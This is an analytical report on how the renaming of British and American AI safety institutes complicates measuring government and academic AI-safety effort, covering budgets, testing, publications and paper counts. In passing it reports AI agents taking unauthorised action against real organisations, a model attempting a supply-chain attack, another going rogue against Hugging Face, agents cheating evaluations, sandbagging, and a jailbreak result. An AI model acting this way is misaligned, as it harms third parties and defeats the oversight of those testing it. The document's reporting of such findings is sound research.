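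In that statement Kyle called the institute's subjects the priorities its team had "always focussed on". But in December the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit", which implies that the focus had changed. Beaumont's account fits the founding paper, but Kyle's fits the institute's published work. The first technical results, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological skills, the ability of AI agents to act by themselves, and the strength of safeguards. AISI's list of posts includes none from before the renaming that is mainly about bias, so its researchers had apparently published little about the subject that ministers removed from its remit.

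### Testing and research on loss of control

The institute's central task under both names was testing models before their release, which it had begun doing by February 2024. In November and December 2024, the British and American institutes reported on their joint pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. After the renaming, the British institute examined an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 to see whether the model would act against its users' intentions. In 2026 it measured the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 with the US institute, which also had a new name by then.

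AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, presents results from this testing since November 2023 as one continuous record, despite the change of name. Beaumont wrote that month that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. DSIT gave the same figure the following July, so the figure is too vague to show whether testing sped up or slowed down.

The institute's published work on loss of control increased. In August 2024, before the renaming, it announced planned projects on safety cases focused on loss of control and autonomy. Less than four weeks after the renaming, it set out its approach to technical solutions "for misuse and loss of control". That spring it published a paper on how to evaluate control measures for AI agents and released RepliBench, a set of tests for signs that a model could copy itself without human help. Later in the year its researchers compared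 ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during a test, and released a software library for control experiments. In 2026 they studied whether AI agents could break out of sandboxes, the sealed environments used to test them, and whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

Tracking this work by the tags on the posts would be misleading. The "Control" tag first appears in April 2025, eight months after the institute announced work on loss of control. The "Safety Cases" tag last appears on 10 February 2025, four days before the renaming, but the institute published another safety case in May under the tag "Red Team", so the work had moved to a different tag, or perhaps a different team.

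The subject also became less hypothetical. In December 2025 the UK government's press release on the trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that early signs of autonomy had appeared only in controlled experiments, and that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the institute's tests. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). In September it also reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this more often in simulations than the company's earlier models.

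An incident like this is hard to sort by subject because it began as a test of hacking skill, which belongs under cyberattacks, and became a case of lost control. Counting it under both headings would make the total too high. A function rule avoids this problem as long as its total includes each piece of work only once, however many of the three dangers the work concerns.

### Money for outside researchers

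The institute also funds research elsewhere. The government announced £8.5 million for its first large scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that an initial £4 million would go to about 20 projects, or about £200,000 each, which was the maximum grant. The scheme was meant to deepen understanding of the challenges that AI would pose to society, according to DSIT's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, so much of it may fall outside catastrophic risk. Applications opened in October 2024, and the institute named the 20 winners on 3 April 2025, after its change of name. A count by label would therefore put the scheme's announcement under "AI safety" and its awards under "AI security".

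The second scheme, the Alignment Project, is much closer to catastrophic risk. It funds research on making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. It started in July 2025 with Anthropic among its backers, according to UKTN's *OpenAI and Microsoft pledge millions to fund UK’s AI Security Institute* (2026). It made its first grants in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries. According to the UK government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund was worth £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

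Official descriptions of the £27 million differ. According to the press release, the fund would now make the money available, and a second round would follow. The Alignment Project says on its website that it awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round alone. If the website is right, the average grant was about £450,000, well within the £1 million limit. If the £27 million was meant to cover both rounds, the average was lower.

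An analyst also can't simply add the £27 million to the institute's £66 million, because the institute is one of the fund's backers and its own contribution would be counted twice if it came out of that budget. The other backers include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, and the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes. Their money belongs in a worldwide count of catastrophic-risk effort but not in a count of British public spending.

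### What the institute published in 2026

AISI's list contains 41 posts from 1 January to 26 October 2026, compared with 33 in all of 2025 and 23 in 2024. The posts vary greatly in size, from international agreements and notes on software to reports on months of testing.

Cyberattacks are the largest subject of the institute's work in 2026. It found that the length of the hacking tasks AI models can complete by themselves was doubling every few months, and that this growth had sped up. It also found that the most recent open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, a smaller gap than through most of 2025. In its work on biology, it found that removing dangerous material from an open model's training data made the model safer, but that people might be able to undo this with further training.

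Other posts have little to do with security in the ordinary sense. One reports a pilot study, done with the government's Future of Work Unit, of whether AI makes workers more productive at common tasks. Another examines whether chatbots say they are machines when asked, and a third examines sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An organisation rule counts all of these as the institute's output, but a function rule for catastrophic risk would leave them out.

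The institute's research on how AI influences people seems to have grown after the renaming. Of the five posts tagged "Human Influence", one was published before it and four after. One of the later four is a study of political persuasion with over 76,000 participants, which Beaumont says was the institute's first paper in *Science*. In 2023 the government had grouped persuasion and effects on democracy with bias, as effects on society. Ministers ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech in 2025, but the institute kept working on other subjects in the same group.

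### Three readings of the new name

Ministers argued that the new name fits the work better. The institute's tests had dealt mainly with weapons, hacking and safeguards since at least May 2024, and the public might reasonably have taken "AI safety" to mean work on children's apps or self-driving cars. The budget offers some support, since the government described the £66 million as continued funding and later planned to maintain current operations. But officials have not found the word "security" sufficient either. In July 2025 a minister, Clark (2025), told Parliament in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* that the institute had been set up to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", a description that fits the old name as well as the new. A year later DSIT's annual report called the institute's work "AI safety and security research",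 which is probably the most accurate short description of it.

The Center for AI Policy thought the change might dangerously narrow the institute's work, though it said that arguing over the name was a waste of time. It feared that a focus on human perpetrators would neglect AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown, as well as systems that merely malfunction in water supplies, power grids or financial markets. That fear was reasonable on the evidence of February 2025, because the announcement did not mention loss of control.

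The institute's later work addresses most of the Center's warning. The Alignment Project, the control research and the tests for sabotage all concern AI systems that misbehave without a human attacker, and Kyle acknowledged that danger in his letter ten days after the Center published its warning. The part about ordinary malfunctions is still partly valid. The institute has published much more on models that deceive or disobey than on models that fail by accident in a waterworks, and its list of posts gives little sign that anyone there has made such failures a priority. This gap affects the count only if the function rule includes large accidents of that kind, which the three subjects of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control do not clearly cover.

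Khlaaf (2025) is the chief AI scientist at AI Now, an American research group critical of the technology industry. She took the institute's partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was interested in using advanced AI for defence and national security, just as the big AI companies were beginning to sell their models for those purposes. Such models can leak sensitive training data and have security flaws. Khlaaf feared that the institute would examine them superficially and pass them before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, kept separate from partnerships with industry.

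Khlaaf's point about independence is the stronger one. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, although another unit had negotiated it. The institute has since expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind and accepted money from OpenAI for the Alignment Project, and it tests all three companies' products. It has still published embarrassing results. Beaumont says its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards revealed dozens of weaknesses, and its September report on GPT-6 Astra probably displeased OpenAI. But the companies give access voluntarily, and outsiders can't tell what the institute has chosen not to publish.

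There is less evidence that the institute has turned towards defence. The science ministry still funds it, and none of its listed posts concerns military use of AI. Assessing whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent also requires experts on nerve agents, many of whom work for defence ministries. But work on military uses might well be secret, so an absence of publications proves little. If the institute did move staff from testing models for weapons risks to helping the armed forces use them, its catastrophic-risk effort would fall, but published figures would not show this because its budget and headcount would stay the same.

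### The result under each rule

Under the label rule, the UK has one AI Safety Institute at the end of 2023 and 2024 and none at the end of 2025, although the institute had a budget of £66 million for 2025/26. The label also overstates work in the earlier period. The UK spent £27.7 million on the Bletchley Park summit, a two-day conference, in 2023/24, according to DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. A search for spending on "AI safety" would include this sum, which is more than two-fifths of the institute's 2025/26 budget.

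Under the organisation rule, the institute's work continued. Its planned budget fell by 9% in its second year under the new name, before the government promised more. Its technical staff roughly tripled between May 2024 and early 2026, and it published more each year. But this rule misses similar work by new bodies, including work on loss of control. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported that the October 2026 budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

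Searching for the new label produces the opposite mistake. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association techUK, counted over £415 million for "AI security" in the same budget. The institute's £120 million is 29% of that, and the rest goes to a biosecurity programme and two projects that use AI to defend computer networks. A strict function rule might count only the institute and the agentic unit, for a total of £160 million. A broader rule that includes the biosecurity and cyber projects would reach about £455 million. Either total is defensible only if the analyst applies the same rule to earlier years.

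The institute's staff can't be counted by function without knowing who works on what, but the headcounts allow a rough test. Suppose all of the roughly 30 researchers in May 2024 worked on catastrophic risk, which is a high estimate. The institute would still be doing more of that work in 2026 if about a third of its 100 or more technical staff were on it. Its publications suggest a higher share. Judging by titles and summaries, the posts directly about weapons, cyberattacks, safeguards against misuse or loss of control made up about 8 of the 23 posts in 2024, 14 of the 33 in 2025 and 21 of the 41 in the first ten months of 2026. Another reader might classify several posts differently, and posts are a poor measure of effort, but only a very different classification would show a decline.

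Searching for "AISI" avoids some of the problems caused by the new name, because the institute has used the same initials in both periods. The institute has also added a note about its new name to older pages, such as Ilott and Leung's review, *Our First Year*. However, the initials also bring up other bodies. In 2024 the institute used "AISI" for its American counterpart too, and Australia now has its own AI Safety Institute. A search for "UK AISI" would remove most of these results but would also miss documents that use only the full name. DSIT's budget tables print both the full name and the initials, so the institute's funding is easy to find.

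## What the US institute did under three names

The US institute changed its name from AISI to CAISI in June 2025 and to CAISSI by October 2026, so no single search term finds all its work. It also publishes little about itself. Much of what outsiders know about what happened there in 2026 comes from journalists and from letters by members of Congress seeking information.

### The task lists compared

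The institute's written tasks changed a good deal when it lost the word "safety", and hardly at all when it lost "AI".

| Task | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall job | Lead federal work on "AI safety and trust" | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and research | Same |
| Tests of advanced models | Yes, with companies' voluntary cooperation | Yes, by voluntary agreement, for national security risks such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | Same |
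| Discrimination and privacy | Included | Not listed | Not listed |
| Foreign AI | Not in the founding announcement | Compare it with American AI, track its adoption, look for backdoors and foreign influence | Same |
| Other governments | Cooperate with allied institutes | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and seek US dominance of standards | Same |

For the institute's third name, NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" throughout the list. It also changed the partner on standards from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, named in the 2025 list, to "NIST staff", a small edit and the only other one.

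A function rule for catastrophic risk excludes the work on discrimination and privacy that the institute lost in 2025. It also excludes the institute's new task of resisting foreign regulation, which is trade diplomacy. That task could even reduce catastrophic-risk work elsewhere if the foreign rules would have made companies test their models for weapons skills. Assessing foreign AI is mixed work, because the US Department of Commerce told the institute to follow the state of international competition, which is economic intelligence, but also to look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and other "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' models.

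Neither of the later lists includes loss of human control. The institute's focus in both is "demonstrable risks", and in June 2025 a sceptic could have argued that loss of control didn't qualify because nobody had yet demonstrated an AI system escaping its operators. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that provides AI models and tools. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, told a House hearing that this loss of control showed how urgent the institute's mission was, according to FedScoop. The lists give weapons and cyberattacks only as examples, so they don't rule out treating loss of control as part of that mission.

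The staff also kept working on the subject. NIST's page for the institute features a post about AI agents that cheat in evaluations. Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was still the institute's head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A count of job titles containing "AI safety" would therefore have included his, a year after the institute dropped the phrase from its name.

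### Ten million dollars a year

The institute received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, which run from October 2023 to September 2026 and cover almost the whole life of its first two names. The amount stayed the same after the 2025 renaming, though inflation reduced what it could buy. Shortly before the renaming, Axios had suggested that the resources the administration put into NIST would reveal more about its priorities than the institute's name. By that test, little changed, at least for the institute itself.

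The institute's $10 million was part of the $55 million for AI research and measurement in NIST's latest appropriation of $1.85 billion, according to a letter to House appropriators from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signatories. Treating all of NIST's AI money as safety spending would give a figure five and a half times the institute's budget, but counting only the institute's money might miss relevant research funded by the other $45 million.

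Transformer put the institute's funding for 2026 higher, at about $15 million. It included half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal agencies' computer systems, because the institute would receive the loan over two years. Including the loan better reflects what the institute could spend that year. But if the institute has to repay it out of later appropriations, a multi-year funding series that includes both the loan and those appropriations in full will count the same money twice.

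Members of Congress have proposed much more. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill from Obernolte, H.R. 9363, that would write the institute into law and provide $20 million a year. Obernolte thought the institute would need closer to $100 million, the amount in the draft Great American AI Act, which he wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan. There are two accounts of why the committee did not raise the figure, and both may be true. FedScoop reported that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million and withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the institute would need. Transformer's sources blamed a procedural rule that held the bill to a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

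The administration did not oppose a larger budget. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology official, told the House committee that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources", since the experts it needs could easily earn more in private companies. But a bill of this kind only authorises spending, and Congress still has to appropriate the money. Comparing the proposed $20 million or $100 million with the actual budget of $10 million would be the kind of mistake that the OECD's manual warns against. In November 2026 the institute's allocation was still $10 million a year, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

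### Why the British budget is six or eight times larger

AP put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer had written in July that the British institute had almost six times the funding of the American one. The figures differ mainly because AP used the $10 million appropriation, while Transformer included the loan, for a total of $15 million.

They also seem to have used different British figures, although neither states which. At $1.33 to the pound, the £60 million that the British government planned for 2026/27 is about $80 million, eight times AP's American figure. The £66 million for 2025/26 is about $88 million, 5.9 times Transformer's. If both had used the £60 million, the ratios would have been 8 and 5.3.

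Either ratio is acceptable as a comparison of budgets but doesn't show how much testing each institute did. Transformer also reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff, a much smaller gap than the one in budgets. If the British figure was the "over 100" technical staff in the science ministry's annual report, the American institute had at most a few dozen people. The British budget may also pay for more computing power and outside research per employee, which a staff count would miss.

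### More than 40 evaluations

*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Companies often supplied versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

The figure isn't broken down by year, so it can't show whether testing sped up or slowed down after the 2025 renaming. It also can't be compared with the more than 30 models that the British institute had tested by December 2025, because evaluators may run several evaluations on one model. American evaluations are less visible in companies' documents. Transformer noted that the safety documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and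 none found by the American one.

The institute's agreements with companies are no easier to count. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allowed testing before and after release and in classified settings. They built on earlier partnerships that the institute had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement then disappeared from the website. White House officials had told the institute to take it down until they finished an executive order on AI, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. An analyst who checked the site in early May and again in June would have found the three agreements gone, though nobody had reported that the companies had withdrawn.

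After the institute lost the word "safety" from its name, its best-known public evaluations shifted from American models to Chinese ones. Its joint reports with Britain in late 2024 covered American models before their release. Under its second name, it published evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. In the first, NIST (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when evaluators used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* followed in November 2025 and tested Moonshot's model on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. A second DeepSeek evaluation came out on 1 May 2026. The institute therefore kept publishing work on cyberattacks and misuse in the year after its renaming.

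### The order to stop publishing

The main known cut in the institute's published output came in June 2026, a year after Lutnick announced its second name, which dropped the word "safety". Administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the institute to stop issuing public assessments of models while agencies carried out Trump's order of 2 June. The Wall Street Journal reported the instruction on 9 June. The institute continued to test models internally.

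The order gave part of the testing to other agencies. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. It also let the head of the NSA decide when to share the results with developers and researchers, as the Republican senator Budd (2026) explained in a letter to the White House. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order set up a new group to do what the institute was already doing. If so, total federal effort on AI-assisted cyberattacks may have risen while the visible part shrank. An organisation rule that counted only the institute would miss the new work, and a function rule would include it in principle but have no figures for it.

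Yet in July the institute published two more assessments. The first covered GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the institute completed it on 8 July, and NIST released it on 17 July. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is dated 8 July but quotes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it on the day of release. The second, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came six days after that release and covers the joint test of another Moonshot model.

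It is more likely that officials relaxed the halt after a few weeks, or approved the two July reports individually, than that the halt applied only to American models. Most of the institute's recent public evaluations had been of Chinese models, so a halt that exempted them would have stopped very little. Still, both reports concern Chinese models that anyone could download or soon would be able to, so publishing them gave away no American company's secrets. In a letter on 26 June, Budd had asked that the institute be free to publish as far as possible, arguing that its work on Chinese models helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Whether his letter had any effect is unknown.

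Publication then seems to have stopped again. AP reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research, and late that month NIST's page for the institute still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment among its news. Officials' testimony is better evidence of a cut than a gap in the list of reports, because the institute's output is irregular. About five months passed between the evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro, when no one had ordered a halt.

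The reports also became narrower. The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation found that the company's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on propaganda. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, complained to Lutnick about the omission and pointed out that the administration's own AI Action Plan had called for the institute to study such censorship and publish its findings as appropriate. The omission would count as a loss in a broad measure of AI safety work but not in a measure of catastrophic-risk work, because the parts of the GLM-5.2 report on weapons and cyberattacks are substantial. In ten tests, the model never refused to build exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into software. It also answered sensitive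 biology questions more often than the American models did.

Outsiders have learned little about what replaced the public reports. In early August, just after the deadline for setting up a voluntary review process, a group of Democratic senators asked the White House to explain how it assessed advanced models, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in November the administration refused to give key documents about its voluntary testing framework to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, with which it had agreed to a deal after a public records lawsuit.

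### Three heads in four months

The institute's leadership was also unstable in 2026. In April the White House removed the institute's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer reported that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. Raman still held that role when AP published its article in November.

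Meanwhile the White House took a larger part in running the institute. Around April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it. In October Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former government officials told AP that the institute's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

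Critics told AP that political appointees might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and money. The institute had lacked influence where it was. In Transformer's account, its staff appear to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government blocked access to it, but their results had little effect on the decision. A measure of effort would still count that test in full, because it records the work done regardless of its influence.

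A change in reporting line can distort a staff count because people may keep doing the same job under a different employer. If the three officials move to the White House budget, a count by organisation will show the institute losing three people, even though they may still work on the same models. If they become political managers who no longer supervise tests, the lower count will reflect a real loss. Distinguishing between these cases requires a record of what the officials do.

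### Branding or a change of priorities

When Lutnick renamed the institute in 2025, observers disagreed about how much the change meant. MLex wrote in *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role* that the move did not appear to alter the office's work dramatically and reflected Republicans' aversion to the word "safety". MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the survival of the "core mission" under a new name. The group had a reason to be diplomatic, since it was also urging lawmakers to give the institute more resources and authority. Carvao (2025) thought the name marked a turn away from long-term risks and public accountability and towards innovation, speed and competition with other countries.

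The task list is good evidence for Carvao's view. Officials dropped discrimination and privacy, made the institute industry's point of contact and told it to resist foreign regulation. They also told it to compare American and Chinese models, and those comparisons soon became its most prominent reports. On catastrophic risk, though, MLex's judgement held up well for about a year. The budget stayed the same, companies kept submitting unreleased models, and the published evaluations covered hacking and malicious requests.

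The events of June 2026 do not fully support either view. Cairncross, one of the officials who ordered the halt, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, both wanted security to play a larger part in evaluating models. Carvao's picture of an administration in a hurry best fits White House advisers such as David Sacks, who warned that overzealous testing might slow the release of new products. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the institute tests, argued for giving it more resources. So the halt is weak evidence that removing "safety" from the name led officials to neglect dangerous models. It is better evidence for Carvao's other concern, the loss of public accountability, because the government moved work on those dangers out of public view.

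### What the "Super Intelligence" order does to a search

Trump's order of 29 September 2026 to replace "AI" with "SI" created a separate problem for anyone counting federal work. According to the full text in Hindustan Times, the order covers agencies' correspondence, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies do not have to change earlier regulations, presidential orders, contracts, grants or other historical documents. Statutes also keep the old term, since a president cannot rewrite them.

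The order gave "Super Intelligence" the same definition that existing law gives "artificial intelligence". That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people, so it can include a spam filter.

To see the effect on a yearly count, suppose that federal agencies publish 100 documents about AI every month, and that from October 2026 half use only the new term, a quarter use only the old one and a quarter use both.

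| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents about AI | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Found by searching for the old term | 1,200 | 1,050 | 600 |
| Found by searching for the new term | 0 | 225 | 900 |
| The two results added together | 1,200 | 1,275 | 1,500 |

Federal work appears to fall by half in two years in a search for the old term, and to grow from nothing in a search for the new one. Adding the two results gives a 25% rise, because documents that use both terms are counted twice. The decline also looks gradual by calendar year, because 2026 includes nine months of the old usage. By federal fiscal year, the old and new usage fall almost entirely in separate years, because Trump signed the order one day before fiscal 2026 ended.

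Web pages are a worse problem than dated documents, because agencies can change them retroactively. NIST's *Super intelligence*, a page about the agency's AI work, dates from 2017 but was edited on 30 September 2026, the day after the order. A search for pages titled "artificial intelligence" now misses it. In *Super Intelligence*, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, calls itself a major federal funder of "SI research". The government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* lists a July 2025 order about exporting American AI technology as "The American SI Stack". An analyst who repeats an old search on the live web may therefore find less work even for years before the new term existed.

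The abbreviation "SI" is ambiguous at NIST, the American authority on measurement, because it also stands for the International System of Units, the modern metric system. A search of NIST's publications for "SI" will return work on kilograms and seconds as well as AI. The full phrase is also ambiguous. In November 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, renamed its AI policy programme "Super Intelligence Policy". Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* reserves the term for persistent, goal-directed agents that outdo human experts in several ways, and contrasts them with chess engines and spam filters. The government uses the term much more broadly, so a search for "Super Intelligence" will mix the two senses.

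Officials have adopted the term "Super Intelligence" unevenly. On 6 December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that officials had mostly complied, but several large departments used both terms. A State Department page called a programme its flagship effort on Super Intelligence but used "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, and half of the 12 projects it listed from its science office had "AI" in their names. Searches for either term will find such pages, so the number of documents containing "AI" may fall much less than the number of times officials use it.

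Politicians have been slower to switch. The Daily Beast's *Trump's Bizarre Renaming Crusade Hits Humiliating Snag* cites a Washington Post analysis that found only one in 12 online posts about AI by Republican politicians since the order had used Trump's term. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said that from next year Congress would not call AI "SI" except when referring to models close to superintelligence in the stricter sense. A search for the old term may therefore still find work by Congress and the states but miss work by federal agencies, making the agencies' activity appear to shrink by comparison.

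The legal definition may still change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send Trump draft legislation defining "Super Intelligence", with advice on whether the new definition should widen or replace the existing definition of AI. The order did not require him to publish the draft, and it is unclear whether he met the deadline. Giella, writing eight days after the deadline, still gave the order's original definition. If Congress adopts a new definition, the federal term will cover a different set of technologies, so even an analyst who searches for both terms will no longer be counting the same thing.

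## Counting research papers by keyword and by content

Research papers are easier to count than the work of a government institute because AI conferences publish complete lists of accepted papers, and almost every paper has a title and an abstract (a one-paragraph summary). Most authors work at universities and companies, so counting papers also shows whether research on AI's dangers shrank outside government while officials were removing "safety" from agency names.

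### How the two counts work

To count papers by keyword, an analyst writes a list of words and counts the papers each year whose title or abstract contains at least one of them. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, starts from such a list to count papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences. The list has separate parts for fairness, privacy, transparency and security. The security part, which supplies the count for "security and safety", has 15 terms, including "safety", "red teaming", "attacks" and "fraud detection" but not "alignment" or "jailbreak".

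Many useful keywords have several meanings. Silva and Oduro point out that "alignment" can mean matching up two images as well as making AI systems pursue human values. Stanford HAI therefore has people check the papers that contain the most ambiguous words, such as "bias", and has a language model check the rest. These checks can remove irrelevant papers, but they can't find relevant papers that use none of the keywords.

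To build a classifier, the analyst writes a definition of safety research, with rules for borderline cases, and gives it to a language model along with one paper's title and abstract. The model assigns the paper to a class. The analyst repeats this for every paper from every year, then divides the number of safety papers each year by the total accepted that year. Without this division, the growth of the conferences would look like growth in safety research. The ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, so a subject could nearly triple its output without increasing its share of papers.

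An analyst who improves the definition or the model has to reclassify the old papers with the new version. Otherwise, the count will have a break that doesn't reflect a change in the research.

### Safety papers from 2023 to 2026

Two projects have applied this method to tens of thousands of papers. A public tracker released in July 2026 used the model DeepSeek V4 Flash to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model put each paper in one of four classes: safety of advanced AI; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety class, and gave each of them one of 17 subjects and a score for how central safety was to the paper.

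Silva and Oduro's ten conferences are the tracker's three, a general AI conference, three on language processing and three on ethics. Their classifier worked in two stages. First, a cheap model sorted the papers into four classes much like the tracker's. They told it to keep a paper when unsure, because a paper dropped at this stage could not be recovered later. Then a newer version of the model checked the remaining papers against a description of about 4,100 words, which included worked examples of difficult cases. Silva and Oduro removed the papers in which this model judged safety to be a side note.

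| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (part) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, three conferences: safety papers | 101 | 370 | 744 | 999 |
| Share of accepted papers | 1.5% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| Classifier, ten conferences: safety papers | 160 | 580 | 1,282 | – |
| Share of accepted papers | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% | – |
| Keyword count, six conferences: responsible AI | 992 | 1,278 | 1,521 | – |
| Of which security and safety | 276 | 521 | 641 | – |

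Between 2023 and 2024, the number of safety papers rose by 266% in the tracker and by 263% in Silva and Oduro's study. Conference growth explains only a little of this increase. If safety's share had stayed at its 2023 level, Silva and Oduro would have found about 216 papers in 2024 instead of 580.

The agreement between the two projects is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Both cover three of the same conferences, which supply 59% of the papers Silva and Oduro studied. Both also used DeepSeek models, and their four classes have nearly the same names. A mistake in the models or class definitions would probably appear in both sets of results.

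Safety research kept growing after the British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names. The 2025 figures are weak evidence of this, because authors submit papers about half a year before a conference, and many had finished theirs before Britain renamed its institute in February 2025. The 2026 figures are better evidence. They cover only ICLR and ICML, but those two had already published more safety papers than they and NeurIPS together did in 2025. ICLR and ICML also accepted more papers overall, up from about 7,000 to 11,979, but safety's share rose too, from 6.1% at the three conferences in 2025 to 8.3% at the two in 2026. In the tracker's data, safety's share was similar at all three conferences, so leaving out NeurIPS probably makes little difference.

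### Why the keyword count grew more slowly

According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the number of responsible-AI papers rose 29%, from 992 in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024, compared with more than 260% in the two classifier studies. Much of the gap arises because responsible AI also includes privacy, fairness and explanations of automated decisions. Using responsible-AI papers to measure work on catastrophic risk would have missed almost all of the growth.

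Stanford HAI's count of "security and safety" papers is a fairer comparison. It rose by 89% in 2024, still only a third of the increase the classifiers found. In 2025 it rose by another 23%, while the number of safety papers doubled in the tracker and rose by 121% in Silva and Oduro's study.

The keyword list found too many papers at first and too few later, at least by the classifiers' definition. Stanford HAI's six conferences include all three of the tracker's. In 2023, its security and safety terms matched 276 papers, nearly three times as many as the tracker found. In 2025, they matched 641, fewer than the 744 the tracker found at its three conferences. At least 103 of the tracker's safety papers must therefore be missing from Stanford HAI's 641, and the real number is probably much higher.

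The words on the list explain much of this. Terms such as "fraud detection" and "attacks" bring in older security research that the classifiers leave out. Papers on alignment are counted only if they also use another listed word. Stanford HAI counts interpretability, the tracker's largest safety subject, under transparency, and its count of transparency papers fell by 10% in 2024. Keyword counts can overstate growth when a label becomes fashionable and understate it when researchers adopt new terms that a fixed list lacks.

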